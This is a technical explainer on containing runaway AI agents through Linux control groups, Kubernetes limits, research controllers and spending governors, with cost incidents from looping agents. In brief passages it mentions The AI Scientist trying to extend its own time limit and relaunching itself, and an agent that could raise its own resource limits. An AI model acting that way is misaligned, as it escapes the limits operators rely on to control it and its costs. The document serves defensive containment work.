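But a cap can also give an attacker a different way to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that a session budget stops the attack from continuing to increase the bill, but the attack can still use up the budget and interrupt the task. The same can happen to a budget that many customers share. If a customer-service agent has a cap of $200 a day, 59 attacked sessions at $3.40 each would exhaust it, and the remaining customers would get no answers until the next day.

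## Can the operating system contain an agent's use of memory and processor time?

An operating system can limit the memory and processor time that an agent's commands use, whether or not the agent cooperates. Linux does this with control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes whose combined use it measures and limits. Cgroups have been part of the Linux kernel since 2008, and container software uses them to limit each sandbox.

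Control groups are very effective against a program that multiplies or grows steadily. Coding agents are harder to limit because they use little memory most of the time but sometimes need several gigabytes for a second or two.

### How Linux slows, pauses or kills a group

Control groups form a tree. An operator might create one group for all the agents on a machine and a smaller group inside it for each agent, and the larger group's limits apply to everything in it. A new process joins the group of the process that started it, so an agent can't escape its limit by starting more processes. Each group appears as a directory of small files, and the operator sets a limit by writing a number into one of them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, the default for each limit is "max", which means no limit.

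An operator might set the soft memory limit, `memory.high`, to 2 GB and the hard limit, `memory.max`, to 3 GB for an agent whose tests need 4 GB.

1. Until the group uses 2 GB, neither limit has any effect.
2. Above 2 GB, Linux slows the group's processes and tries to free memory. It never kills a process for exceeding this limit, and under extreme conditions the group may keep growing.
3. If the group reaches 3 GB and Linux can't free enough memory, it carries out an out-of-memory kill inside the group.

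This kill can't affect a process outside the group, such as a large database on the same machine. The protection is incomplete if the groups' limits add up to more memory than the machine has, because the machine can then run out before any group reaches its limit.

Inside the group, Linux still tends to kill large processes. It would probably kill a test runner using 2.8 GB and leave an agent program using 185 MB running, and the agent would detect that its command had failed. The operator can instead set `memory.oom.group`, which makes Linux kill every process in the group. That avoids leaving only some of a program's processes running, but it also kills the agent program if it shares a group with its commands.

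Under the soft limit, `memory.high`, a test that needs 4 GB may make almost no progress while Linux holds it near 2 GB. The documentation therefore recommends this limit for groups that a separate program watches, since that program can grant more memory or end the work.

For processor time, `cpu.max` sets a quota for each period, which is 100 milliseconds (ms) by default. A quota of 200 ms per period gives the group as much time as two processor cores can provide. A test that runs on 16 cores at once uses up this quota in 12.5 ms and then waits 87.5 ms for the next period. The quota leaves time for other programs, but it doesn't stop an agent limited to half a core from repeating the same useless command for months.

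A quota also limits a group when the rest of the machine is idle. Another setting, `cpu.weight`, avoids this by dividing processor time only when groups compete for it. Two busy groups with weights of 100 and 50 get two-thirds and one-third of the time, and either can use all of it when the other is idle.

The `pids.max` setting limits the number of processes, which stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. If every process starts one copy per round, one process becomes 512 after nine rounds and 32,768 after fifteen. The copies share most of their memory at first, so they are likely to fill the process table before they reach a memory limit. With `pids.max` at 500, Linux refuses to start the 501st process. Such a limit could have contained The AI Scientist's program when it kept relaunching itself. `pids.max` also counts threads, the parallel strands of work within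 one program, so setting it too low can break a legitimate test suite.

The 500 existing processes keep running, so the operator still has to pause or kill them. Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in the group. The processes lose no work, but they still occupy memory, and a connection to a model provider may time out while they are paused. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` kills every process in the group, including any that start during the kill, which a person killing processes one by one could easily miss.

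An agent that can write to its own group's files could raise these limits, much as The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit. The operator therefore has to deny the sandbox write access to those files.

### Requests and limits in Kubernetes

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, which distributes them across machines and sets up the control groups. Kubernetes groups containers into pods of one or more. For each container, the operator can set a request and a limit for memory and for processor time.

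According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, Kubernetes adds up the resources requested by the pods on each machine and places a new pod only where the total still fits, even if the pods already there are nearly idle. Once the pod is running, Linux makes a container wait if it reaches its processor limit and may kill it if it exceeds its memory limit. In Kubernetes 1.36, slowing a container down as its memory use grows was still an experimental feature, so the standard settings provide only the hard memory limit.

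If limits are higher than requests, the limits on a machine can add up to more memory than it has. This is called oversubscription or overcommitment. Suppose each agent requests 250 MB and has a limit of 4 GB. A 128 GB machine has room for 512 agents based on their requests, but their limits add up to 2,048 GB. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the practice as very common and warns that containers can exhaust a machine's memory if they all use more than they requested.

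When a machine runs short of memory, Kubernetes is likely to evict pods that are using more than they requested. This suits agents poorly, because the busiest ones are the most likely to lose their work. An agent waiting for a model's reply uses about 185 MB, which is below its request, while an agent running its tests uses well over its request.

An operator can avoid this by specifying only the limit, which Kubernetes then also uses as the request, but with 4 GB each, only 32 agents fit on the machine. Specifying neither is worse, because a single container can then use all of the machine's memory. It can do so even if none of its processes grows, because Kubernetes allows folders whose files are held in memory, and Linux can't free that memory until something deletes the files.

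### Why one memory limit suits an agent badly

The best measurements of how agents use memory come from the 144 coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded in early 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash, which they ran on their own machine, for the other 111.

Memory stayed near 185 MB until a tool call raised it. In the Haiku runs, tool calls took 28.5 per cent of the time but accounted for 98.5 per cent of the bursts above 300 MB. The pattern was weaker with GLM, where tool calls took 35.8 per cent of the time and accounted for 67.3 per cent of the bursts. The increase depended on the command. Git operations, which manage versions of the code, added 13.5 MB on average. Most test commands in the Haiku runs added no more than about 500 MB, but those in the medical imaging run caused its peak of 4,060 MB.

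Reserving 4,060 MB for that run leaves over 90 per cent of the memory unused on average. A limit at the average of 264 MB wastes little, but the first large test would exceed it, and Linux would kill a process that needed the extra memory for only a second or two. Any limit between the two would waste less memory than reserving 4,060 MB, but Linux would still kill some processes.

Zheng and colleagues compare this run's peak, 15.4 times its average, with ratios of about 1.5 for serverless programs and 2 to 3 for microservices, the small permanent programs that make up many websites. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because 15.4 comes from their most extreme run while the other figures are typical. A run that rises briefly from 185 MB to 500 MB has a ratio below 3. But different tasks had peaks from 197 MB to 4 GB, and an operator who doesn't know which task is coming has to allow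 for the largest.

Repeated tests make it harder to choose a memory limit. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs (85 per cent) and 108 of the 111 GLM runs (97 per cent), the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Some memory, up to 502 MB, stayed in use from one attempt to the next, so a limit high enough for the first attempt may cause a kill on the fifth.

If a kill destroys the whole container and the agent's context, the operator has to start a new container and agent program. This took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time in these runs, or two and a half to four minutes for the median task of about eight minutes. The new agent may also approach the problem differently and not reach a solution that the old one was close to finding.

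Where the same tasks run many times, operators can find a suitable limit by experiment. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the developers first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. They took this method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), which reports that differences in computer set-up can change a coding score by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. Part of the reason, according to a summary of Anthropic's work by the machine-learning software company ZenML, is that if a container's hard limit equals its guaranteed memory, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

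A developer's new request has no earlier runs from which to predict its memory use. However, a high limit wastes memory only if the operator also reserves that amount. An operator can give every agent a 4 GB limit but reserve much less, relying on the agents' bursts of memory use not coinciding, or can try to control each burst separately.

### A separate limit for each command

Zheng and colleagues built a controller, AgentCgroup, that takes the second approach. It works in four steps.

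1. Before a shell command runs, the agent can declare how much memory it expects to need, for instance "high" for a test suite and "low" for reading a file.
2. A small program intercepts the command and puts it in a temporary control group of its own, with a soft limit based on the declaration. The agent program stays outside this group, so a limit meant for the tests doesn't slow it down.
3. If memory runs short, AgentCgroup delays the less important commands and, if necessary, freezes them. It does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel.
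4. If Linux still has to kill a command, or slows it beyond recovery, AgentCgroup adds a message to the command's error output. The message gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job, such as running fewer tests at once.

The controller is fast because it runs in the kernel. Zheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitoring program would be too slow, because it needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and respond. Their measurements only partly support this. The fastest memory growth they recorded was 3 GB per second, or 150 MB in 50 ms. A monitor that takes 50 ms to respond would fail on a machine that is almost out of memory but might be adequate on one that keeps a few hundred megabytes free. However, they took readings only once a second, so memory use may have briefly grown faster.

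A test of the controller replayed recorded memory use at 50 times its original speed. Three processes ran together, one with high priority and two with low priority. Their peak memory use totalled about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Linux killed one of the low-priority processes when the controller was not used, but all three finished when it was. The controller delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority one took only 2.8 per cent longer.

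In a second test with 1,300 MB, enough for all three, the controller shortened the high-priority process's longest waits for memory. The 95th percentile, the wait that only 5 per cent of requests exceeded, fell from 71 to 50 ms.

This is very limited evidence. The difference between 66 and 100 per cent is one process out of three, and two of the three replayed the same recording. Zheng and colleagues compared AgentCgroup with no isolation between processes, not with Linux's existing limits, carefully set, so part of the benefit might be available without new software. No model took part in the replay, so the test did not cover the agent's declarations or its response to error messages, which distinguish AgentCgroup from an ordinary controller. The controller also needs changes to Linux that kernel developers were still reviewing when the paper appeared.

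### How many agents can share a machine?

The test had three processes and a shortage of 12 per cent. A shared machine can hold far more agents and run much further short of memory. Suppose that 100 agents share a 128 GB machine and each uses 0.25 GB while it waits for a model's reply, which leaves 103 GB free. If an agent's test briefly needs another 3.8 GB, as in the most extreme recorded run, the machine can hold 27 of these bursts at once, using 102.6 GB. A 28th would exhaust its memory.

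If the bursts are independent, 28 are extremely unlikely to happen at once. Zheng and colleagues found that demand was at its peak less than 2 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the average number of simultaneous bursts is two, and the chance of at least 28 at a given moment is about 3 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The table also assumes independence but uses a more cautious 10 per cent.

| Agents on the machine | Memory left for bursts | Burst that exhausts it | Chance at a given moment |
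|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 120 GB | None | 0 |
| 100 | 103 GB | 28th | About 1 in 3 million |
| 150 | 90.5 GB | 24th | 1.4 per cent |
| 200 | 78 GB | 21st | 44 per cent |

With 100 agents, three times as many as strict reservation allows, the machine would be short of memory for about 11 seconds a year. With 150, it would be short of memory for about 20 minutes a day. An operator who adds agents gradually and sees no problems at 100 could therefore run into serious ones soon afterwards.

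Most tests are much smaller than this. If each one raised an agent's memory use to only 500 MB, all 100 could run at once and use 50 GB.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation above assumes the agents run their tests independently. An operator may start 100 agents together on similar tasks, so that they reach their tests at about the same time. Or dozens of waiting agents may receive their replies together after an outage at the model provider. If all 100 started a large test at once, they would need 405 GB, more than three times what the machine has. The chance of this depends on schedules and outages, which the calculation doesn't cover.

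Slowing or freezing the agents may not resolve such a shortage. Suppose that 41 of them start tests together and each has taken 2.5 of the 3.8 GB it needs. They hold 102.5 GB, only 0.5 GB is free, and none can finish. If the controller freezes them all, they keep their memory, so it has to move some of that memory to disk or kill a test. Killing one frees 2.5 GB, enough for two others to finish, and each test that finishes then releases 3.8 GB for the rest. AgentCgroup's evaluation didn't create such a deadlock, because the high-priority process could always continue while the others waited.

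Operators oversubscribe memory on a very large scale despite these risks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on one of DeepSeek's models, describes training that needed millions of sandboxes at once and "aggressive memory overcommitment" on the machines that ran them. Each machine enforces its own safety limits, so a shortage stays local and no central program has to track the exact state of the whole system. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek's system checks a machine's measured processor and memory use before it adds a sandbox. This check keeps new agents off a busy machine but doesn't prevent the agents already there from starting their tests at the same time.

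### Holding a command back until there is room

A command that hasn't started uses no memory or processor time, so delaying it ties up less of both than delaying one that is half finished. Li and colleagues built TideSand around this idea. It puts a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and the model. When a reply contains a command, the proxy holds that part of the reply until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, this looks like a model that is slow to answer. The proxy lets simple actions, such as reading or editing a file, straight through.

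TideSand has to estimate what a command will need before it runs. It reserves the highest processor use from the sandbox's last three demanding tool calls, unless that peak is at least half of the sandbox's limit, in which case it reserves the whole limit. For example, if a sandbox has a limit of eight cores and its recent peaks were one, two and three cores, TideSand reserves three. If any of those peaks had been five, it would reserve all eight.

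The proxy releases the command if total processor use, including the new reservation, stays within 70 per cent of the machine's capacity. It applies a similar test to memory traffic, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory. It also counts commands released in the last ten seconds that haven't yet reached their expected use. Otherwise, it would treat the same free cores as available to several commands released together.

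Memory needs a different method because a waiting agent keeps the memory it already has. TideSand stops adding sandboxes when predicted memory use exceeds 80 per cent. If the existing sandboxes push memory use past 90 per cent, TideSand finds the agents that are waiting for a model's reply and moves most of their memory to disk, starting with the largest. When the reply arrives, TideSand reads the memory back before releasing the command.

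TideSand can also undo a command that needs more resources than expected. Before each of a few demanding commands, it saves a copy of the sandbox's processes and files. If the machine stays above 85 per cent of its processor capacity or memory traffic for three seconds, TideSand stops some of these commands, restores the copies and runs the commands again later. The copies include the running agent program, although Zheng and colleagues wrote that an agent's context can't be saved this way. Restoring a copy doesn't reverse anything outside the sandbox, so a command that had already sent a paid request might send it again. In the experiments, TideSand undid fewer than one command in 200.

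Li and colleagues tested TideSand with two models and three sets of tasks on a machine with 64 cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded each agent run once, then replayed the model's replies while actually running the commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, which sets aside each sandbox's full allowance. On one set of scientific tasks, strict reservation used only 23 per cent of the processor capacity and never more than a fifth of the memory.

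Simple oversubscription was sometimes faster than TideSand, but it distorted the results, most clearly in tasks where an agent has to make a program run faster. Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs on shared machines. Under simple oversubscription, the scores averaged 77 per cent higher than with strict reservation, with a standard deviation of 278 per cent. With TideSand they averaged 4 per cent lower, with a standard deviation of 14 per cent. Two runs with strict reservation differed by 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The spread of TideSand's error is nearly three times as wide as this normal variation, although Li and colleagues describe the two as almost indistinguishable.

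The speed figures may also leave out some long waits. The queue lets a small command pass a larger one that doesn't yet fit, so a large command could wait while small ones keep overtaking it. Li and colleagues measured speed only until 80 per cent of the tool calls were complete, so that a few slow ones wouldn't dominate the result. That measurement would mostly exclude commands stuck at the back of the queue.

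In their comparison of TideSand with other systems, AgentCgroup performed little better than the loosest form of oversubscription. Only 52 to 84 per cent of its longer commands finished within 10 per cent of their normal time, a share 9 to 42 per cent below TideSand's. This measure counts a delayed command as a failure, and AgentCgroup deliberately delays commands to keep them from being killed.

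Li and colleagues also tested their own adaptation of AgentCgroup. It couldn't create a control group for each command, so it limited the whole sandbox, and it used a fixed rule to simulate the agent's response to feedback. The comparison is good evidence that slowing commands makes timing tests unreliable, but not that the original AgentCgroup fails to prevent kills.

TideSand might not prevent the shortage in the example of 100 agents. Its rules for releasing a command are based on processor use and memory traffic, not on how much memory the command will occupy. If each test needs eight cores, the rules allow only about four tests at once on the 56 cores that Li and colleagues gave the sandboxes, and memory does not run short. If each test needs one core, the rules allow up to 39 at once. Those tests and the idle agents would need 173 GB, so Linux would have to move about 45 GB to disk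 or start killing processes.

Zhang and colleagues built TenonAgent for this problem. It predicts how much memory the next action will need and delays the action if too little is free. It can also remove an idle sandbox completely and rebuild it when the agent needs it again. In their tests, every task succeeded during bursts in which demand for memory reached 8.6 times the supply, and tasks ran up to 5.5 times as fast as without control. They claim these results only for the workloads and settings they tested. A sandbox running a background server might still have to stay in memory.

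### Work outside the control group

A control group counts only what its own processes use. If an agent sends a demanding query to a database on the same machine, the database does the work, and Linux counts the memory against the database's group. The agent can make the database unusable for everyone while its own group stays far below its limits. This may be how the accounting agent disrupted its company's transactions.

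Limits set on one machine also don't apply to another. The DN42 agent's five servers had 240 virtual processors in total, and a control group on the agent's own machine could not have measured or restricted them.

A paid model call uses almost no processor time and no additional memory on the agent's computer, because the provider's computers do the work while the agent program waits. Linux can count the data that the program sends, but it has no record of the price, so a call that costs $3 can look the same as one that costs a tenth of a cent. Linux can still stop the calls if another program tracks the spending. That program could freeze the agent's control group when the total reaches a set amount, provided that the provider's cost data arrives in time.

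## How do budgets for tokens, calls and money stop a runaway?

A spending governor can calculate the most that each call could cost before the agent makes it, and refuse the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover that amount. This way, it doesn't have to wait for the provider's cost data. Everything the agent does that costs money has to go through the governor, which is usually a gateway, a program that holds the real access keys and forwards the agent's requests.

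### Reserving money before each call

Chen, Lyu and colleagues built a gateway that does this with tokens (*Bounded Autonomy*, 2026), and the same steps work with money. Suppose an agent has $1.10 left and is about to send 100,000 tokens to a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

1. The gateway calculates the maximum cost. The input costs 30 cents. The gateway can't predict the length of the reply, but it can set a maximum of 16,000 tokens, which the provider enforces and which would cost 24 cents. The call can therefore cost at most 54 cents.
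2. It reserves 54 cents by moving them from the available balance to a total for calls in progress. The agent now has 56 cents available.
3. It sends the request to the model.
4. It records the actual cost when the reply arrives. The reply is 2,000 tokens long and costs 3 cents, so the whole call cost 33 cents.
5. It releases the other 21 cents, which brings the available balance to 77 cents.
6. It refuses any call whose maximum cost exceeds the balance. A second call, slightly more expensive because the context has grown, costs 34 cents and leaves 43. A third could cost up to 56 cents, so the gateway refuses it.

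The third call would probably have cost about 35 cents, which the agent could afford, but the gateway refuses it because a long reply would have broken the budget. A lower maximum reply length brings the reservation closer to the actual cost, but it may cut off a long answer. Chen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 output tokens per call with one model and 32,000 with another.

Sometimes the connection fails after the gateway has sent a request, and it's unclear whether the provider will charge for it. Chen and colleagues' gateway keeps the money reserved until this is resolved, and doesn't blindly resend the request. If it released the money and retried at once, the agent could pay for two calls when money had been reserved for only one.

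The gateway also has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Suppose 20 workers share a budget of $10 and each tries to make a $5 call. If each worker reads a balance of $10 and starts its call, together they spend $100. Subtracting the $5 before the call doesn't help if the check is a separate step, because all 20 workers can read the balance before any of them changes it. With an atomic reservation, the first two workers reserve the whole $10 and the gateway refuses the other 18. A database can do this with a single instruction that subtracts $5 only if at least $5 remains.

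Some cloud services already check the budget before running a task. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a limit for customers who rent time on quantum computers. Braket rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS has announced a similar control for AI models, Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and enforces it before a request reaches the model. Such a check is fully reliable only if it also reserves the cost of each request. Otherwise, 20 simultaneous requests could all pass against the same remaining budget.

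Servers are harder to budget for than model calls because their cost depends on how long they run. A gateway can reserve one hour's rent at a time, renew the reservation every hour, and shut the server down when the budget can't cover the next hour. The DN42 agent's servers and services cost about $272 an hour, so a gateway with a $100 budget would have refused the whole set-up at the start.

### How far can spending pass a limit?

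Many governors don't reserve money and act only on costs they learn about later. The most that an agent can then spend beyond the limit is

overshoot = *N* × *c* + *r* × *D*

where *N* is the number of calls in progress when the governor acts, *c* is the most that one of them can cost, *r* is the spending rate and *D* is the metering delay, the time between spending the money and acting on it. Suppose an agent crosses its limit at noon and the governor finds out at *D* hours past noon. By then the agent has spent another *r* × *D*. The governor now refuses new calls, but the *N* calls it has already let through may each add up to *c* to the bill. If the agent's spending is accelerating, *r* has to be the highest rate it can reach.

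Model calls in progress usually add little to the overspend. Fifty calls that can each cost 54 cents add at most $27. The delay adds far more. An agent that spends $272 an hour can spend about $6,500 beyond a $100 alert threshold if the alert is delayed by a day. The next table also includes the accounting agent, which spent about $50,000 in under an hour. The table assumes that nothing else stops either agent.

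| Metering delay | Overshoot at $272 an hour | Overshoot at $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $5 | $830 |
| 10 minutes | $45 | $8,300 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $50,000 |
| 8 hours | $2,200 | $400,000 |
| 24 hours | $6,500 | $1.2 million |

An operator can allow for a small overshoot by setting the alert below the real limit. That doesn't work for a $100 budget with a possible overshoot of $6,500, so the operator has to reduce the delay or the spending rate.

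A governor can reduce the delay by tracking what the agent buys instead of waiting for the bill. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log records a server rental or a model call within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. The governor can read this log and multiply each item by its list price. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot at the DN42 agent's rate falls from $6,500 to $45.

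An operator can slow spending by blocking expensive server types in the agent's account, as an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ recommends. The agent could still rent hundreds of small servers, so the account also needs a limit on their number.

A spending limit can stop a runaway agent that a limit on requests per minute may miss. *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial from the internet infrastructure company Fastly, sets up a separate key for each engineer. The key triggers an email at $300 a month, stops working at $400 and allows 500 requests a minute. The accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. If it took more than about half an hour, it averaged fewer than 500 calls a minute, and the rate limit might never have affected it. At roughly $3.30 a call, the $400 limit would have stopped it after about 120 calls.

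### Which cloud controls stop spending?

Some of the controls that large cloud providers call "budgets" only send messages. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets in Azure, its cloud service, warns that going over a budget doesn't stop consumption. Cost data typically arrives within 8 to 24 hours, Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. In the worst case these delays add up to 49 hours, in which the DN42 agent would have spent about $13,300. A customer can set the budget to trigger an automatic shutdown, but only after the same delays.

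An older AWS control, AWS Budgets, can send an alert or take an action such as removing permission to create more servers. AWS updates the budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the alert goes out.

Updating spending data more often can itself cost money. Snowflake, a data-storage company, says in *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) that customers can shorten the wait for new consumption data to one hour, but the budget then uses more computing, which they pay for.

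Google and AWS both introduced limits in 2026 that stop services automatically. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google's version pauses new use of a service once a project reaches its monthly budget. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the cap acts on list-price estimates, which are available much sooner than actual costs. Enforcement still isn't immediate. Requests in progress finish, and the customer pays for any spending over the budget.

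Each Google cap covers one service in one project. Only four services are eligible, two for calling AI models and two for running customers' programs on demand. Virtual servers aren't among them, so a Google cap wouldn't have stopped an agent that rented servers as the DN42 agent did. When a cap pauses one of the four services, servers and storage already running keep adding to the bill.

The cap also resets each month. If an agent stuck in a retry loop reaches its cap on 20 May and keeps sending requests, Google starts accepting them again on 1 June, and the loop can cost the full amount every month until somebody stops it. A person can lift the cap earlier to restore the service, but it then won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount, so lifting it before fixing the loop removes the protection.

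AWS offers a broader spend limit that pauses a whole project and stops all its resources, but only a limited number of customers can use it so far. The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS describes the limit as the most the customer will pay in a month, before tax. AWS's instructions for restarting a paused project refer to "usage that was not charged", which suggests AWS may absorb some of the spending above the limit, at least until the customer restarts the project. If so, AWS covers some of the overspending caused by its metering delay, while Google charges customers for overspending of this kind.

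Customers can also turn on earlier controls. AWS can then block new resources about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive active resources at about four. This schedule suits spending that rises gradually. If an agent uses up a month's budget in an hour, there are no days of warning, and all the controls may become due at once.

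| Control | Speed | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Azure budgets | Data after 8 to 24 hours, checked every 24 hours | Sends a message; can start the customer's own automation |
| AWS Budgets | Updates typically 8 to 12 hours apart | Sends a message; can take an action the customer has set up |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Faster estimates, but not immediate | Pauses new use of one service in one project |
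| AWS spend limits | No figure given | Pauses the whole project |

Willison (2026), a software developer, argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hard caps should be on unless the customer deliberately removes them. He expects that most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000, despite the usual objection that they don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. He gives no survey to support this, and a hospital or a payment company may well disagree, but his proposal lets them opt out. It would also protect people who never think to set a limit.

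### A $5 balance that kept refilling

In *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor describes asking Codex to revive an ambitious project before a trip to Europe. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a remote computer, and he wasn't checking it because his connection abroad was poor. He came home to find that OpenAI had repeatedly charged him $5, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

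A prepaid balance of $5 is a hard cap on spending, but automatic top-ups removed it. Each time the agent used up the balance, OpenAI charged the card and the agent continued. Albergotti had never limited the number of top-ups. A maximum of four a month would have stopped the loop after $20 plus whatever was already in the account. Nearly 100 small charges may also be easier to overlook than one of $500.

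Codex's explanation to Albergotti, that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally", is weak evidence of the cause because it is a model's account of a fault in its own product. The charges are better documented and are enough to show how the top-ups failed to contain the loop.

### A $600 limit and an $812 month

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a developer who had set more limits than Albergotti. Besides the $600 monthly limit, the organisation's account had alerts at 80 and 100 per cent and a $600 cap on automatic top-ups. The July bill still reached $812.47 after the agent moved to a second, metered source of model calls.

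The developer concluded that the limit worked like a notification, but acknowledged being unable to see how OpenAI had implemented it. A metering delay could also explain the bill. The incident cost about $453, all on 19 July, and usage during the rest of the month cost about $359. If most of that $359 was spent before the incident, the account reached $600 after about $241 of the incident's spending, and the remaining $212 followed on the same day. A hard limit that acted on data several hours old could have allowed that. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether OpenAI refused requests after 19 July.

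The case also shows that a governor has to cover calls made outside the agent and to more than one provider. The agent's scripts ran as separate programs, so Codex's request log did not record their calls, and a counter inside Codex would have missed them too. The scripts could also use Google's Gemini models, with another key from the same file. Google billed the developer for that use, which a limit at OpenAI could not have covered.

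A gateway can cover both if it holds all the keys and the agent has none. The agent and the company's product had shared one Gemini key, so the developer couldn't tell how much of the bill from Google the agent had caused. The developer now recommends giving each service its own key and keeping live keys out of any folder where an agent works.

### Budgets that subagents inherit

Subagents can defeat a budget if each new one receives a fresh allowance. If an agent starts five subagents and each of those starts five more, down to four levels below the first agent, there are 781 agents in total. With $5 each, they could spend $3,905.

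The total budget stays fixed if a parent agent has to pay for its subagents out of its own budget. Suppose an agent has $20, gives $4 to each of four subagents and keeps $4. If one subagent gets into a loop, it can spend at most $4, and the others can still finish. Unspent money returns to the parent. The agents could instead share the $20 as one balance, which wastes less when their needs differ, but then a looping subagent could spend all of it.

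Dividing a budget also limits how many levels of subagents can work. If an agent splits $20 evenly among five subagents, and each subagent splits its share the same way, each gets $4 at the first level, 80 cents at the second and 16 cents at the third. A gateway that has to reserve 54 cents for a call would refuse every call at the third level.

A parent could still get around the limit by replacing a failed subagent with a new one and giving it more money from a higher-level budget. Chen and colleagues prevent this by attaching each allowance to a subtask instead of an agent. Restarting the agent, renaming it or changing its plan doesn't renew the allowance, and the agent can't create extra funded subtasks.

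### Counting steps, time and repeats

A money budget may not stop a slow, cheap loop, such as one in which two agents kept answering each other for nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A time limit would have stopped them. Chen and colleagues' gateway ends a run after 35 minutes and a single tool call after two minutes. It also allows at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per run.

Step limits are easy to apply, but they don't determine the cost. At $4.50 per million tokens, 100 calls cost 90 cents with 2,000 tokens of context each, but $90 with 200,000. A step limit works best with a limit on context length.

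A repetition detector is meant to stop a loop before it reaches any of these limits. The one in Chen and colleagues' gateway checks recent calls for identical requests, repeats of the same error, and series of calls that change nothing in the business's records. It applies fixed rules instead of calling another model, so the checks use no tokens.

A rule that only counts repeated commands would cause many false alarms, since most of the coding agents that Zheng and colleagues recorded ran the same test at least three times in a row. A better rule also compares the files, because running a test on changed code is a new attempt. If the code and the result are both unchanged, the run is probably a repeat. Some programs give different results on identical code, so a detector should still allow a few repeats.

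If the detector acts after ten repeats, a loop like the accounting agent's costs about $33 instead of $50,000. But that agent may have changed the record slightly with each attempted correction, in which case a search for identical calls would find nothing and a search for the same error would work better. A detector that checks only the last 20 calls will also miss a loop that repeats every 40 calls, and it may stop an agent that is rightly waiting for a slow job.

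### Circuit breakers

TechRadar reports that Forcepoint recommends circuit breakers for agents. In software, a circuit breaker is a counter that cuts off access to a service after repeated failures. For example, it might let calls through until five in a row fail, then block every call for ten minutes. After that, it lets one test call through, restoring access if the call succeeds and blocking calls for another ten minutes if it fails.

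If a fault never clears, the failing tool receives about ten calls in the first hour. This also reduces the load on a recovering service, because hundreds of agents don't all retry at the moment it comes back.

A breaker on one tool doesn't stop the agent from paying for model calls. Even with a breaker on its formatting tool, the accounting agent could have kept asking a model for other ways to correct the record. The governor should therefore end the run or pass it to a person after two or three failed tests. An operator can also put a breaker on the spending rate, for instance to pause any run that spends ten times its usual amount in five minutes.

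### When a person has to approve

Some spending is large enough to need a person's approval. In the discussion following *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, one reply proposes that Codex ask before it moves from a subscription to metered use. Each approval would cover a fixed amount for the task, because people soon click through repeated warnings without reading them. The developer liked the idea but pointed out that a question inside Codex wouldn't have stopped scripts that already had a key. So the gateway has to ask for approval and block the spending until someone gives it.

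An agent can easily stay below a threshold that applies to each purchase, even by accident. None of Albergotti's $5 top-ups would have reached a $20 threshold. The gateway should therefore apply the threshold to the run's total spending so far.

A server's hourly price is also misleading. The person should see what the server will cost by the time somebody next checks on it. If an agent rents equipment for $272 an hour at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill is about $17,100.

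### Releasing the budget as work progresses

An agent with a single budget for the whole task can use all of it on the part where it is stuck. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the task into subtasks in advance and releasing tokens for a subtask only when the work it depends on is complete. A customer-service task might consist of finding a booking, cancelling it and issuing a refund. A program outside the agent, not the agent itself, determines whether the cancellation is finished by checking the company's records, and the agent gets tokens for the refund only if the booking has been cancelled.

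The size of each allowance comes from earlier runs with no attacker. Chen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the subtasks needed and chose a level that covered 95 per cent of the training tasks. They then adjusted it according to how far similar estimates had missed on tasks left out of the calculation. The allowance is

allowance = 1.02 × the larger of (estimated need, maximum size of the first call)

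They also put 10 per cent of the whole budget into a recovery pool, which is not refilled. If a subtask runs out of tokens or the gateway detects a loop, the agent may try again with tokens from this pool, up to three times per run.

Suppose a $10 task has five equal subtasks. Each subtask gets $1.80, and the remaining $1.00 goes into the pool. An agent that completes the first subtask and gets stuck on the second can spend at most $1.80 + $1.80 + $1.00 = $4.60. With a single budget, it could have spent all $10.

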